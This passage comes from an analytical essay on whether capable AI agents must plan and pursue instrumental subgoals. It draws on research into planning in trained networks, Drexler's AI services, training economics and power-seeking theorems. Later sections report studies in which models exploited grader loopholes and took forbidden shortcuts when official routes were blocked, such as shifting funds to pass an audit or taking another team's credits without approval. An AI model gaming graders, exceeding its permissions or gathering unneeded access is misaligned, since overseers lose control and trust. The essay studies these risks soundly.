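Their conclusion is also about behaviour. They say a capable AI will be well described as choosing actions to produce outcomes, often within constraints and never perfectly. Inferring from this that the AI contains a search process depends on the argument about saving calculation, and therefore on how new the obstacles are.

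### How much of the economy does this reach?

Barnett and Gillen write about AI that could cure cancer or carry out something like the Manhattan Project. In a footnote, they concede that some economically useful tasks, such as writing fairly simple code, lack some features of hard tasks, and that an AI could do them without the dangers they describe. They therefore don't claim that their argument covers all paid work.

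Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen), estimates that research and development accounted for only about 20 per cent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. American employers also spend roughly 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so if Barnett and Gillen's argument applied to all research jobs and to nothing else, it would cover about a twentieth of what employers spend on labour.

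The true share could be lower, because much research work is routine. For example, the most important task O*NET lists for medical scientists is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. The share could also be higher, because many people outside laboratories have to work out solutions to problems too, though most of these problems are surely very different from curing cancer.

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research, because complete research jobs require not just abstract reasoning but long projects, coordination with other people and often physical work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 tasks. If they are right, most of the early commercial value of AI will come from work that Barnett and Gillen's argument doesn't cover.

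However, commercial value doesn't determine what developers build first. AI is already producing new results in theoretical research, which needs no laboratory, while agents still fail many ordinary office assignments. A company may therefore have a system that can plan how to solve unfamiliar problems long before it has automated most office work.

### What an agent has to know about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved part of this argument in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that each action will lead from one state of the world to another.

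The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The agent sees the current state completely, has at least two actions, and faces probabilities that don't change. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Someone who knows only how the agent acts when given different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most

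|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a supplier answers 90 per cent of queries and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as the best possible agent. The estimate is then within about 14 percentage points of the true rate if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, and within about 4.5 points if it can handle goals with 101. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their world.

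The proof obtains the probabilities by making the agent choose between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might have to choose between getting at most 80 answers from its next 100 queries and getting more than 80. A competent agent would choose the second. As the threshold rises, the agent will switch to the first at around 90, which reveals that the supplier answers about 90% of queries. Richens and colleagues also proved that this can't work with agents that pursue only immediate results, because even a perfect agent of that kind needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

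The theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything, but in an office the accountant can't see what is in the legal department's archive. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a world model.

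None of this shows that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent can complete many tasks without planning. In a world with 20 states, for example, there are about 10^26 possible lists of 20 states to visit in order, with repeats allowed. An agent can complete every list using a table with only 400 entries, one for each pair of current state and next target. It looks up the best action for reaching the next target, without taking later targets into account.

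This table wouldn't be enough for the either-or goals in the proof, because the agent also has to judge which alternative is more likely to succeed. But it could do that by applying a formula to stored estimates, without exploring possible futures. The theorem therefore shows that an agent that can reach varied, distant goals must know something about how its world works, but not whether it plans with that knowledge or relies on shortcuts learned in training.

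### Plans inside trained networks

Researchers can look for planning in a network's internal activity. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no planning program built in. They could predict which way the agent would later push boxes across particular squares from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different plan, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The agent also began to benefit from extra time to compute around the point in training when these plans appeared.

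In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it. This is search in Vendrov's narrow sense, or very close to it. The same group had earlier found that the network sometimes walks in circles in difficult positions, which gives it more time to calculate before it pushes a box.

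Ordinary training can therefore produce a planner that nobody designed, at least in a game where memorised responses work badly. But the planner isn't general-purpose. Its mechanism consists of directions on a Sokoban board, and its goal is always to get boxes onto targets, so it couldn't be given an unrelated goal such as closing a company's books.

The evidence from chess is more mixed. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate the chess engine Stockfish's judgements of positions from 10 million games. Without a separate program to search through moves, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. This may suggest that a large enough store of patterns can replace planning, even in chess.

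However, a network that runs without a search program may still look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, another chess engine, does this. When they replaced its internal activity on a single square with activity from a slightly different position, its choice of move often suffered most if the square was involved in a good later move. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. They had chosen puzzles that a weaker network failed, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025) later found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varied greatly between positions.

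The best-known example in language models is a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to that word, though it no longer rhymed.

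The final word works as a small subgoal, since the model chooses it first and then finds words that lead up to it. The process accepts at least some range of goals, because the researchers could substitute another word and the model would still work towards it. This is closer to general-purpose search than what the Sokoban network does, but the plan covers only a single line. The evidence doesn't show whether the same process can handle a goal that takes six steps and several departments. Models mostly write out their plans for work of that length, and the text may not include everything that influenced their choices.

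### Working out steps in new territory

A recent proof shows more clearly what models can do when no known procedure reaches the goal. *3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and in decades of trying nobody had reduced the exponent below 2. Computer scientists came to assume that it was impossible, and they assumed the same about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

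The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent would reduce the work by less than 2 per cent, and the algorithm's enormous fixed costs would swamp even that. The route to the result matters more for the question of subgoals:

1. Earlier researchers had shown that a fast enough method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also speed up 3SUM and shortest routes. They had meant this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard.
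2. That problem amounts to calculating a few chosen entries in the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual fast methods calculate every entry, including those that nobody needs.
3. The new algorithm takes apart a matrix method from 1982 and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.
4. The proof then has to show that few enough operations remain, which depends on special features of an identity from 1981.

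Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Their expertise and the published methods hadn't made the route obvious, so Claude can't have just looked it up. It had to find intermediate results that would lead to the goal, as the accountant must with the unexplained credit.

The discovery fits the recombination view well, since its main ingredients were decades old. It doesn't refute the open-ended view, because the way of skipping operations was new and somebody had to see that it was worth trying. By mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had found a different algorithm for 3SUM on whole numbers, which takes about five pages in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. They also modified known techniques, so more than one new combination of old methods was evidently available,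 though nobody had found any for decades.

The proof shows that a model can construct subgoals on unfamiliar problems, but not whether it compared many possible approaches or recognised a promising one. Claude also checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line, and office work often lacks that kind of feedback. The accountant who finds a rebate clause that would explain the credit may never be able to confirm that this was what the retired manager had agreed to.

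## Could many specialised systems do the work instead?

Varied work may need a planner, but the planner doesn't have to be the system that does the work. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, based his account of future AI on this separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects general ability to come from a large collection of *services* that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or driving a car. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can keep growing. He calls the result *comprehensive AI services*, and says that "comprehensive" in effect means the same as the "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Some of the services may be agents, but no single agent with lasting goals has to run the whole collection.

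A service with a bounded job can still use a great deal of knowledge. A translation system might translate better with knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends when it produces the translated text.

### Closing the books with services

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor, and the gaps are tasks that no service can do yet. Neural networks already turn texts, pictures and products into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things, and he suggests matching tasks to services in the same way. A request that falls into a gap goes to a slower service that trains a new one. The first use is expensive because its price has to cover the data and computing for the training, but later requests of that kind can use the service already trained. If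 ordinary training can't fill the gap, a still broader and more expensive service does AI research to find a method that can.

In the accountant's odd month, such a collection might work like this:

1. A coordinating service sends the bank statement, the accruals and the ordinary invoices to the services that handle them.
2. The merged supplier's statement fits none of these services well. Other offices have the same trouble, so a development service trains a new one to reconcile accounts after a merger.
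3. The new service matches the invoices but can't explain the credit. A planning service suggests three courses: look for the old contract, ask the supplier's former sales staff, or leave the credit in a suspense account until next month.
4. The finance director chooses the contract. One service searches the legal archive and another calculates the rebate, each with access only to what its step requires.
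5. A checking service compares the result with the credit. If they differ, the planning service gets the case back.

Steps 3 to 5 follow Drexler's later writing. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), he describes a cycle of planning, choice, action and feedback, and points out that organisations already run large projects this way. In his *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, several models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals, people choose a plan, and specialised systems carry out the tasks with fixed budgets and authority.

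In an ordinary month, the developers who connected the services have already set the subgoals. In an unusual month, the planning service proposes subgoals and the finance director adopts them, while the archive service only has to find a contract. The planning service does general-purpose search in johnswentworth's sense. Drexler's proposal separates that ability from lasting goals and the power to act, but it still requires someone to build a system that has it.

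*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a critique on Richard Ngo's blog, objects that many complex tasks don't divide into separable parts. For example, while looking for a rebate clause, the archive service might pass over a letter showing that the old supplier had disputed the whole contract. An accountant who knew why the contract mattered would stop and read the letter. Drexler would allow the archive service to have the full story of the credit, since he doesn't tie bounded jobs to limited knowledge. But if every service needs the whole story to do its part well, dividing the work saves little.

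### Would agents win anyway?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act for themselves will beat systems that only advise. He is responding to Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal for "tool AI", which would calculate and display results, as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. Drexler's services may act, so only part of the argument applies to them.

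If people's decisions take up a share h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast. Eventually the person may also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern says, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip.

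The limit matters much less for the monthly close. If the work takes 30 hours and the finance director's decisions take three of those hours, the office can still close its books ten times faster with the director in charge. Few companies would give up control of their accounts to save the last three hours.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. An image classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would gain most from more photographs of cats, and an agent could request them. He reasons that an agent can never do worse than a tool because it can always decline to act, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The agent that invented plausible amounts for bills it couldn't read had not learned that acting didn't help there.

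Drexler and Gwern draw opposite conclusions from some of the same research, including work by Barret Zoph and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to design parts of neural networks. Gwern treats this work as another case where choosing actions produces better AI, while Drexler treats it as an AI development service, whose job ends when the design is finished. Most of Gwern's examples are jobs that end in this way, so they make a good case for letting an AI choose its own steps within a job, but a much weaker one for giving it purposes that outlast the job.

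Drexler answers the economic argument by saying that customers want the services themselves, and that any breakthrough that could produce a general agent could more easily produce better services. He argues that people can guide and monitor fast research from outside its inner loop, and he sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. His later essay calls the alternative *responsive agency*, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

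This answers Gwern fairly well where decisions are slow and consequential, but not in high-speed trading or in war. It also doesn't show that people will refrain from building general agents. Drexler himself expected in 2019 that somebody would build them unless others actively prevented it. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he says little about when people would want agents. *agenty agi how tempting* (2022) tentatively supports Drexler's view, on the grounds that intelligence seems to be the hard part and agency the easy part, more like writing a good prompt. But if agency is easy to add, anyone can add it to a system built as a service.

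Drexler had imagined separate systems for separate services, but a single language model can translate, write programs and read contracts, depending on its instructions. He has acknowledged that this weakens his argument that one system with so many abilities would be needlessly complex.

### Procedures written for a general reader

Users now give such models their roles in writing. A *skill* is a file that begins with a short description of what it does and when to use it, followed by full instructions. Taylor Pearson, who writes about business, compares skills to the standard operating procedures that companies write for employees, and gives closing the monthly books as one example. The agent picks the relevant file for each task. Adding a new type of task therefore takes an afternoon of writing and no training run.

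In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied the skill files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to find out which occupations' work people are handing over in this way. Public collections held 3,797,117 of these files in July 2026, and 887,568 remained after the researchers removed unusable files, duplicates, files in other languages and files unrelated to work. They turned each file's description, and each of 17,951 task statements from O*NET, into a list of 384 numbers and measured how similar the lists were. An occupation's score is the average similarity between its tasks and all the skills, with more weight on its more important tasks.

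Computer programmers came first, with 0.191, management analysts third, with 0.185, and oral surgeons last, with 0.041. The ranking correlates more strongly with Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings of what AI could learn by reinforcement learning (a rank correlation of 0.56) than with records of what people use Claude for (0.26). Lee and colleagues think this is because writing a procedure takes effort, so people do it only where they expect the agent to succeed.

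The score doesn't measure how much of an occupation's work the skills cover. If one file in the collection described a task perfectly and the other 887,567 were unrelated to it, the perfect match would raise the task's score by about a millionth. Another task could score much higher because thousands of files vaguely resemble it, even if none of them does it. Lee and colleagues also used only the descriptions, so a skill counts the same whether or not it works.

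Their finding about pay is more relevant to subgoals. Scores rise with wages among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fall as wages rise among those that require a master's degree or more. Perhaps the best-paid professionals do work that nobody can specify in advance, as the open-ended view would predict. Or perhaps they could write down their procedures but prefer not to, because that would make them easier to replace. Lee and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

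Another possible explanation is that the bottom of the ranking includes oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and dentists, who are highly trained, well paid and work with their hands. Lee and colleagues adjusted for how much current AI tools could speed up each occupation's tasks, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

The same general model reads every skill in a long list, so the list isn't a collection of specialised systems. The model also fills in whatever a skill's writer left out, and how well it does so depends on the model, not on the skill file. For example, if a skill for reconciling accounts doesn't mention mergers, the model can still work out that it needs a list of old and new invoice numbers.

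### Small models for routine steps

Peter Belcak and colleagues argue for systems that really are specialised in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They work for Nvidia, which sells chips that run models of every size and also publishes its own small models. They point out that an agent calls its language model many times during a job, mostly for narrow, repetitive tasks such as extracting a date or filling in a form. A small model, meaning one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, can often do these tasks well enough. They estimate that running a model with 7 billion weights costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

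Their method starts with an agent that already works. The developer records its calls, groups similar ones, and trains a small model for each group. Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could take over about 40 per cent of the calls in one open-source agent, 60 per cent in another and 70 per cent in a third. If all calls cost the same and small models are 20 times cheaper, moving 60 per cent of them would cut the bill by 57 per cent.

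Belcak and colleagues made these estimates by reading how the agents work, not by converting the agents and measuring the results. They also recommend keeping a large model for open-ended reasoning and conversation. In the unusual month, small models could read the invoices and fill in the entries, but a large one would probably still decide to look for the contract. The proposal therefore supports the fixed-list view for most of an agent's individual steps but offers little guidance on who should choose their order.

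### What does the trade in practice show?

Laboratories buy training environments from other companies. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. At Barber and Denain's figure of $200 to $2,000 per practice task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. One builder reported 2.5 million hours of expert labour in a single quarter, equivalent to about 5,000 people working full time.

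Patel regards this trade as a bad sign. In a December 2025 essay, he argues that laboratories are training AI models in skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel because the AI can't learn them on the job. People don't need to practise every program they might use in advance. If AI models will soon learn on the job, he reasons, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can replace workers generally is not close.

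Patel's dilemma is too strict. Suppose an agent needs 50 hours of trial and error to master an accounting program that 10,000 offices use. If each office's agent learns separately, the agents spend 500,000 hours learning. If the developer trains one model and copies it, the learning takes 50 hours in total. Drexler argues more generally that developers can spread the cost of training over any number of copies. A laboratory would therefore train its models in common skills beforehand even if they learned as fast as people do. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that few offices need, because copying saves little there.

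Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil see the same trade as a route to general ability. They founded Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they profit if laboratories believe them. They draw on the history of language models. Developers used to train a model separately for each task, until GPT-3, which was trained on much more, and more varied, text, could do many tasks after being given a few examples in its instructions. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the stage before GPT-3. They calculate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. They estimated that training on the scale they had in mind would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years.

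The analogy is plausible, but nobody had to design the variety in text. Builders have to make and grade environments one by one, and they tend to choose work that is easy to grade, so 10,000 years' worth of tasks could still be much less varied than the work people do. DeepSeek's transfer result partly supports Mechanize's view, but the benchmarks may have been too similar to the training to count as new work.

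A better test would add occupations to a model's training one at a time, in random order, and count the practice tasks it needs to reach a fixed standard in each. If the model needs 1,000 tasks for the second occupation and only 50 for the twentieth, the earlier training has given it general ability that helps it learn new occupations. If it still needs 900 for the twentieth, it is learning each occupation almost separately. All the runs would have to start from the same model, because a better starting model could also explain the improvement.

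That experiment wouldn't settle Patel's complaint, which is about learning after training has finished. To test that, a company could put two copies of one model to work in the same kind of office for ten months and let only one keep its notes. If the copy with notes came to handle the office's quirks while the other kept making the same mistakes, the model would be learning on the job. The newest models' progress at Earthborne Rangers suggests they could do this to some extent, though a board game gives clearer feedback than an office.

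Both sides could be right. Practice in varied environments may teach a model to learn on the job. If so, laboratories would have to buy a great deal of this practice at first, but could stop once the model had that ability.

### What do rare tasks cost?

How far it is worth training AI one task family at a time depends on how much of the work consists of rare tasks. Suppose there are a million task families. The most common comes up a billion times a year, the second comes up half as often, the third a third as often, and so on, down to a thousand times a year for the rarest. This makes about 14.4 billion tasks a year. The 500 most common families account for 47 per cent of them, the 10,000 most common for 68 per cent, and the other 990,000 for 32 per cent.

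Training a specialised system for one family of tasks costs $2 million, for a thousand practice tasks at $2,000 each. The system saves $20 each time it does a task in place of a person. If the training has to pay for itself within a year, a family is worth covering only if it comes up at least 100,000 times in that year. The 10,000 most common families meet this threshold, and people do the tasks in the others.

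If there is also a general system that can do any of the tasks, but it costs a dollar more per task than a specialised one because it runs a larger model for longer, then a specialised system saves only that dollar each time. Its family of tasks must then come up at least 2 million times a year to justify the training, and only the first 500 families do.

| Arrangement | Extra cost in the first year |
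|---|---|
| Specialised systems for all million families | $2,000 billion |
| Specialised systems for 10,000 families, people for the rest | $112 billion |
| General system for everything | $14 billion, plus its development |
| General system, with specialised systems for 500 families | $9 billion, plus its development |

(The costs are in addition to what it would cost merely to run specialised systems.)

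On these figures, a general system would pay for itself within a year if it cost less than about $100 billion to develop. It wouldn't have to be perfect. If it failed at a fifth of its tasks, having people redo them would add about $30 billion, although unnoticed mistakes could cost much more.

The general system also reduces the number of task families worth training on from 10,000 to 500. Patel is therefore right that better learners would make most drilling pointless, but drilling the most common skills would still save money. If models are becoming general, laboratories' orders for training environments should fall first for rare software and unusual procedures. Those orders would be useful evidence, but laboratories don't publish them.

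The result depends heavily on the shape of the tail. If frequency fell with the square of the rank, so that the second family came up a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often, the hundred most common families would make up more than 99 per cent of the work, and specialised systems would be enough for nearly everything. Nobody has measured which curve paid work follows, and O*NET's one-line entries are too broad to show it. Developers can also focus on only a few valuable fields, as SemiAnalysis does in its test, but this leaves the rest of the tail to people.

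Drexler's development services would lower the $2 million figure. If they could produce a new service for $2,000, covering all one million families would cost $2 billion, less than any arrangement in the table. A written skill may cost even less, but it needs a general model to read it, so the user still pays the extra dollar.

Even the rarest family in this example comes up a thousand times a year, whereas the accountant's unexplained credit may never come up again in quite that form. A service built for that credit would have to pay for itself on its first use. A system that can build a service for a single case, use it and discard it is doing much the same work as a general planner.

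## How much instrumental reasoning would training have to instil?

A general planner may be the cheapest way to cover rare tasks, but planning can mean very different things. Three degrees of instrumental reasoning matter here, and an agent could show any of them in the accountant's odd month:

- *Choosing steps within a task.* The agent looks for the old contract because it may explain the credit.
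- *Pursuing convergent subgoals.* The agent gets itself a permanent password for the legal archive, because access will help with many later tasks, whatever they turn out to be.
- *Reasoning about its own training and oversight.* The agent considers who will check the accounts, what they will look for, and how its answer will affect its score.

Whether an agent learns to request documents one at a time or to get permanent access depends partly on how long a stretch of work its developers score. Suppose the agent needs one document a month from the legal department, and asking for it takes five minutes, while arranging a permanent password takes twenty. An agent scored on a single monthly close does best to ask for the document, but one scored on a whole year does best to get the password, because twelve requests would take an hour. Scoring the whole year therefore teaches the agent to acquire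 access, although nobody told it to and the password has no value in itself.

### What each view of work requires

| View | What the work requires | What training may add anyway | Likely form of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list | Recognising a task and following its procedure | Tricks that satisfy a grader | One environment per task family, with checks on each step |
| Recombination | Putting known steps in a new order | More access than the task needs | Varied combinations of skills, graded mostly on results |
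| Open-ended | Inventing steps, and getting information, money or access that nobody planned for | A habit of gathering resources early, and attention to the grader | Long projects in many environments, graded on results |

On the fixed-list view, the procedure already includes any request for a document from the archive, so the agent doesn't need to know why access is useful.

Narrow training can still have wide effects. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's winnings in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with the other or betray them. The opponent was cooperative, so the model learned to betray it. The model then behaved more selfishly in other tests too, such as a game in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. The study used games and questionnaires,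 not office work, but it shows that a developer can't assume that training on one type of task will change behaviour only on that type.

On the recombination view, the agent sometimes has to get information or access before it can take its other steps. Combining steps in this way doesn't depend on a tendency to gather resources. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine string functions in exercises that contained nothing to acquire. But office environments contain passwords, budgets and helpful colleagues, so an agent that practises there has more opportunity to learn that extra access helps it complete tasks.

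The open-ended view implies that training would have to instil more instrumental reasoning. An agent running a two-month project with unforeseen obstacles will sometimes need an account or a budget that nobody set up. Even so, the work requires only the access the project needs, for as long as the project needs it.

Hardly any job requires an agent to reason about its own training. The agent has to know whom to ask and which decisions need a signature, as any new employee learns to. The main exception is AI research. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes monitoring training runs, and an AI that does this well has to understand how training shapes models, including models like itself.

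Training may instil instrumental reasoning even where the work doesn't require it. Practice environments for accounting, law and programming differ widely, but they all have a grader. Working out what the grader checks helps in every environment, so it is a convergent subgoal of training itself. The more environments an agent practises in, the more it gains from a general habit of looking for flaws in graders, rather than learning one grader's particular flaw. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without instructions to do so. Good graders would remove the reward for this habit, but a laboratory that buys thousands of environments will struggle to check them all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on "metagaming", its term for this kind of reasoning, in evaluations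 and in training.

### From usefulness to danger

Some safety researchers believe that a useful general agent is bound to be a dangerous one. Their argument has four steps:

1. *General methods work only because problems overlap.* Averaged over every conceivable task, no method beats any other, since for each test that rewards correct arithmetic one can imagine another that penalises it. Correct arithmetic is useful because real tasks nearly always reward it.
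2. *Some subproblems arise under almost any goal.* Examples are getting money, information, computing power and access, and staying in operation. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, adds that strategies become more alike as agents become more competent, just as two strong chess programs are more likely to find the same solution than two weak ones.
3. *Customers pay for skill at common subproblems.* A program that solves a single unusual problem is useful once, while an agent that can earn money or track down missing information is useful every day.
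4. *The same skills make an agent dangerous if its goals are wrong.* Developers therefore can't remove the danger without removing the usefulness.

The first and third steps are convincing. The second is true, but many common subproblems are harmless. Accountants often match lists and read contracts, for example, and being very good at both doesn't make an agent dangerous. Some pairs of tasks, such as factoring large numbers and playing Go, also have almost no subgoals in common except getting enough computing power.

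The last step mistakes a skill for an inclination. Knowing how to request access to the archive is a useful skill, and an agent that has it becomes a problem only if it collects passwords that no task calls for. The amount of instrumental reasoning matters too. A permanent password might make the agent slightly more likely to finish by Friday, since nobody would have to be at work to let it in, but the company would gladly give up that advantage. The company would also want the agent to let someone switch it off halfway through a task, even though it then won't finish the task.

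A useful agent needs some ability to pursue convergent subgoals, but developers could limit how far it pursues them without making it useless. The argument does identify a problem with training on results alone. Training will favour extra access if it raises the score a little and the score doesn't penalise it.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put convergent subgoals on a mathematical footing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their theorem and criticises it. It applies to an agent that moves between finitely many states. Each state gives a fixed reward, a reward one step later counts for γ times as much (where γ is below 1), and the agent always follows the best possible plan. The power of a state s is

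Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the total reward the best plan earns from s onwards, with later rewards counted for less, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E is the average over the goals the agent might have, so power is the agent's average ability to do well in future across those goals.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or walk into a corridor and then stay in one of two rooms. Shutdown and the two rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step in some order, and every order is equally likely. Shutdown has a power of 2, its average value. The corridor has a power of about 2.67, because the agent can pick the better room. In four of the six orders, one of the rooms is worth 3 points, so a patient agent would avoid shutdown. With nine rooms instead of two, it would avoid shutdown in nine-tenths of the orders.

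The general theorem replaces the rooms with sets of possible futures. Suppose the futures open to an agent in one state include a copy of those open to it in another. Across all reassignments of the rewards, the first state then gives the agent more power at least as often as the second does. Moving to the first state is also the best choice at least as often as moving to the second, provided that no other action leads to either set of futures.

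Thorstad's best objection is that the theorem counts possible goals, while developers train particular ones. A man who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would mean that most reassignments of his values favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. The theorem contains no model of training, so we can't infer from it which goals training produces.

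Another objection applies the same counting argument to a case where the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep. If Dreamland has twenty states and the corridor still has two rooms, the best state is in Dreamland in 20 of every 22 assignments. Either developers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or we can't predict much about what a real agent will do from the number of states. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, and that a defender of the theorem who makes this point has abandoned the counting argument.

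Thorstad also distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power may help with many goals, that agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad summarises, accepts that very capable agents may tend to keep their options open. But getting rid of people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with, and tending to keep options open is different from trying to make them as secure as possible.

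These objections are strong against the theorem as a forecast but weaker against the password example. There, an AI with one ordinary goal scores better over a year's work if it has permanent access. That incentive comes from the particular training environment, so finding it doesn't require counting hypothetical goals. Thorstad is also arguing against a claim about catastrophe, but an employer would object to far less unwanted access than a catastrophe would require.

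Thorstad also argues that language models understand human values too well to pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. He told GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent acts when it gets stuck.

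### When the official route is blocked

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this directly in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent has to validate the audit report for a ledger. It is supposed to reconcile the ledger, but it could instead move funds into a restricted reserve so that the audit passes.

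Across 1,680 attempts, agents took the shortcut 86 times, or 5.1 per cent. The researchers varied the conditions one at a time, with 210 attempts in each:

| Condition | Attempts with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
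| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

(Four of these counts are calculations from differences in percentage points.)

Agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't, so its usefulness evidently influenced them. This is instrumental reasoning, or at least behaviour that responds to incentives in the same way. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route increased the number of shortcuts ninefold.

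The accountant faces the same kind of blocked official route when nobody can explain the credit. The temptation to break rules is therefore greatest in situations the office manual doesn't cover, which is also where, according to the open-ended view, much of the value of work lies. In this experiment, the only honest course was to report the problem and leave the task unfinished. A real office often has another honest route, such as finding the old contract, but it takes some searching. An agent that is better at choosing steps may find that route and have less reason to break a rule.

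Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In one blocked task, a team needed 500 more credits to keep a service running. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without the required approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped.

Misunderstanding explains few of these cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed that in 83 of the 86, the agent took a shortcut to further its task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set the limits. Opening the rules didn't stop these agents, though Thorstad is probably right that models can recognise a bad plan when asked about it. The researchers found no sign of coherent planning against the users' intentions, and most of the agents' explanations linked the shortcut to the assigned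 task.

### Do agents gather more power than they need?

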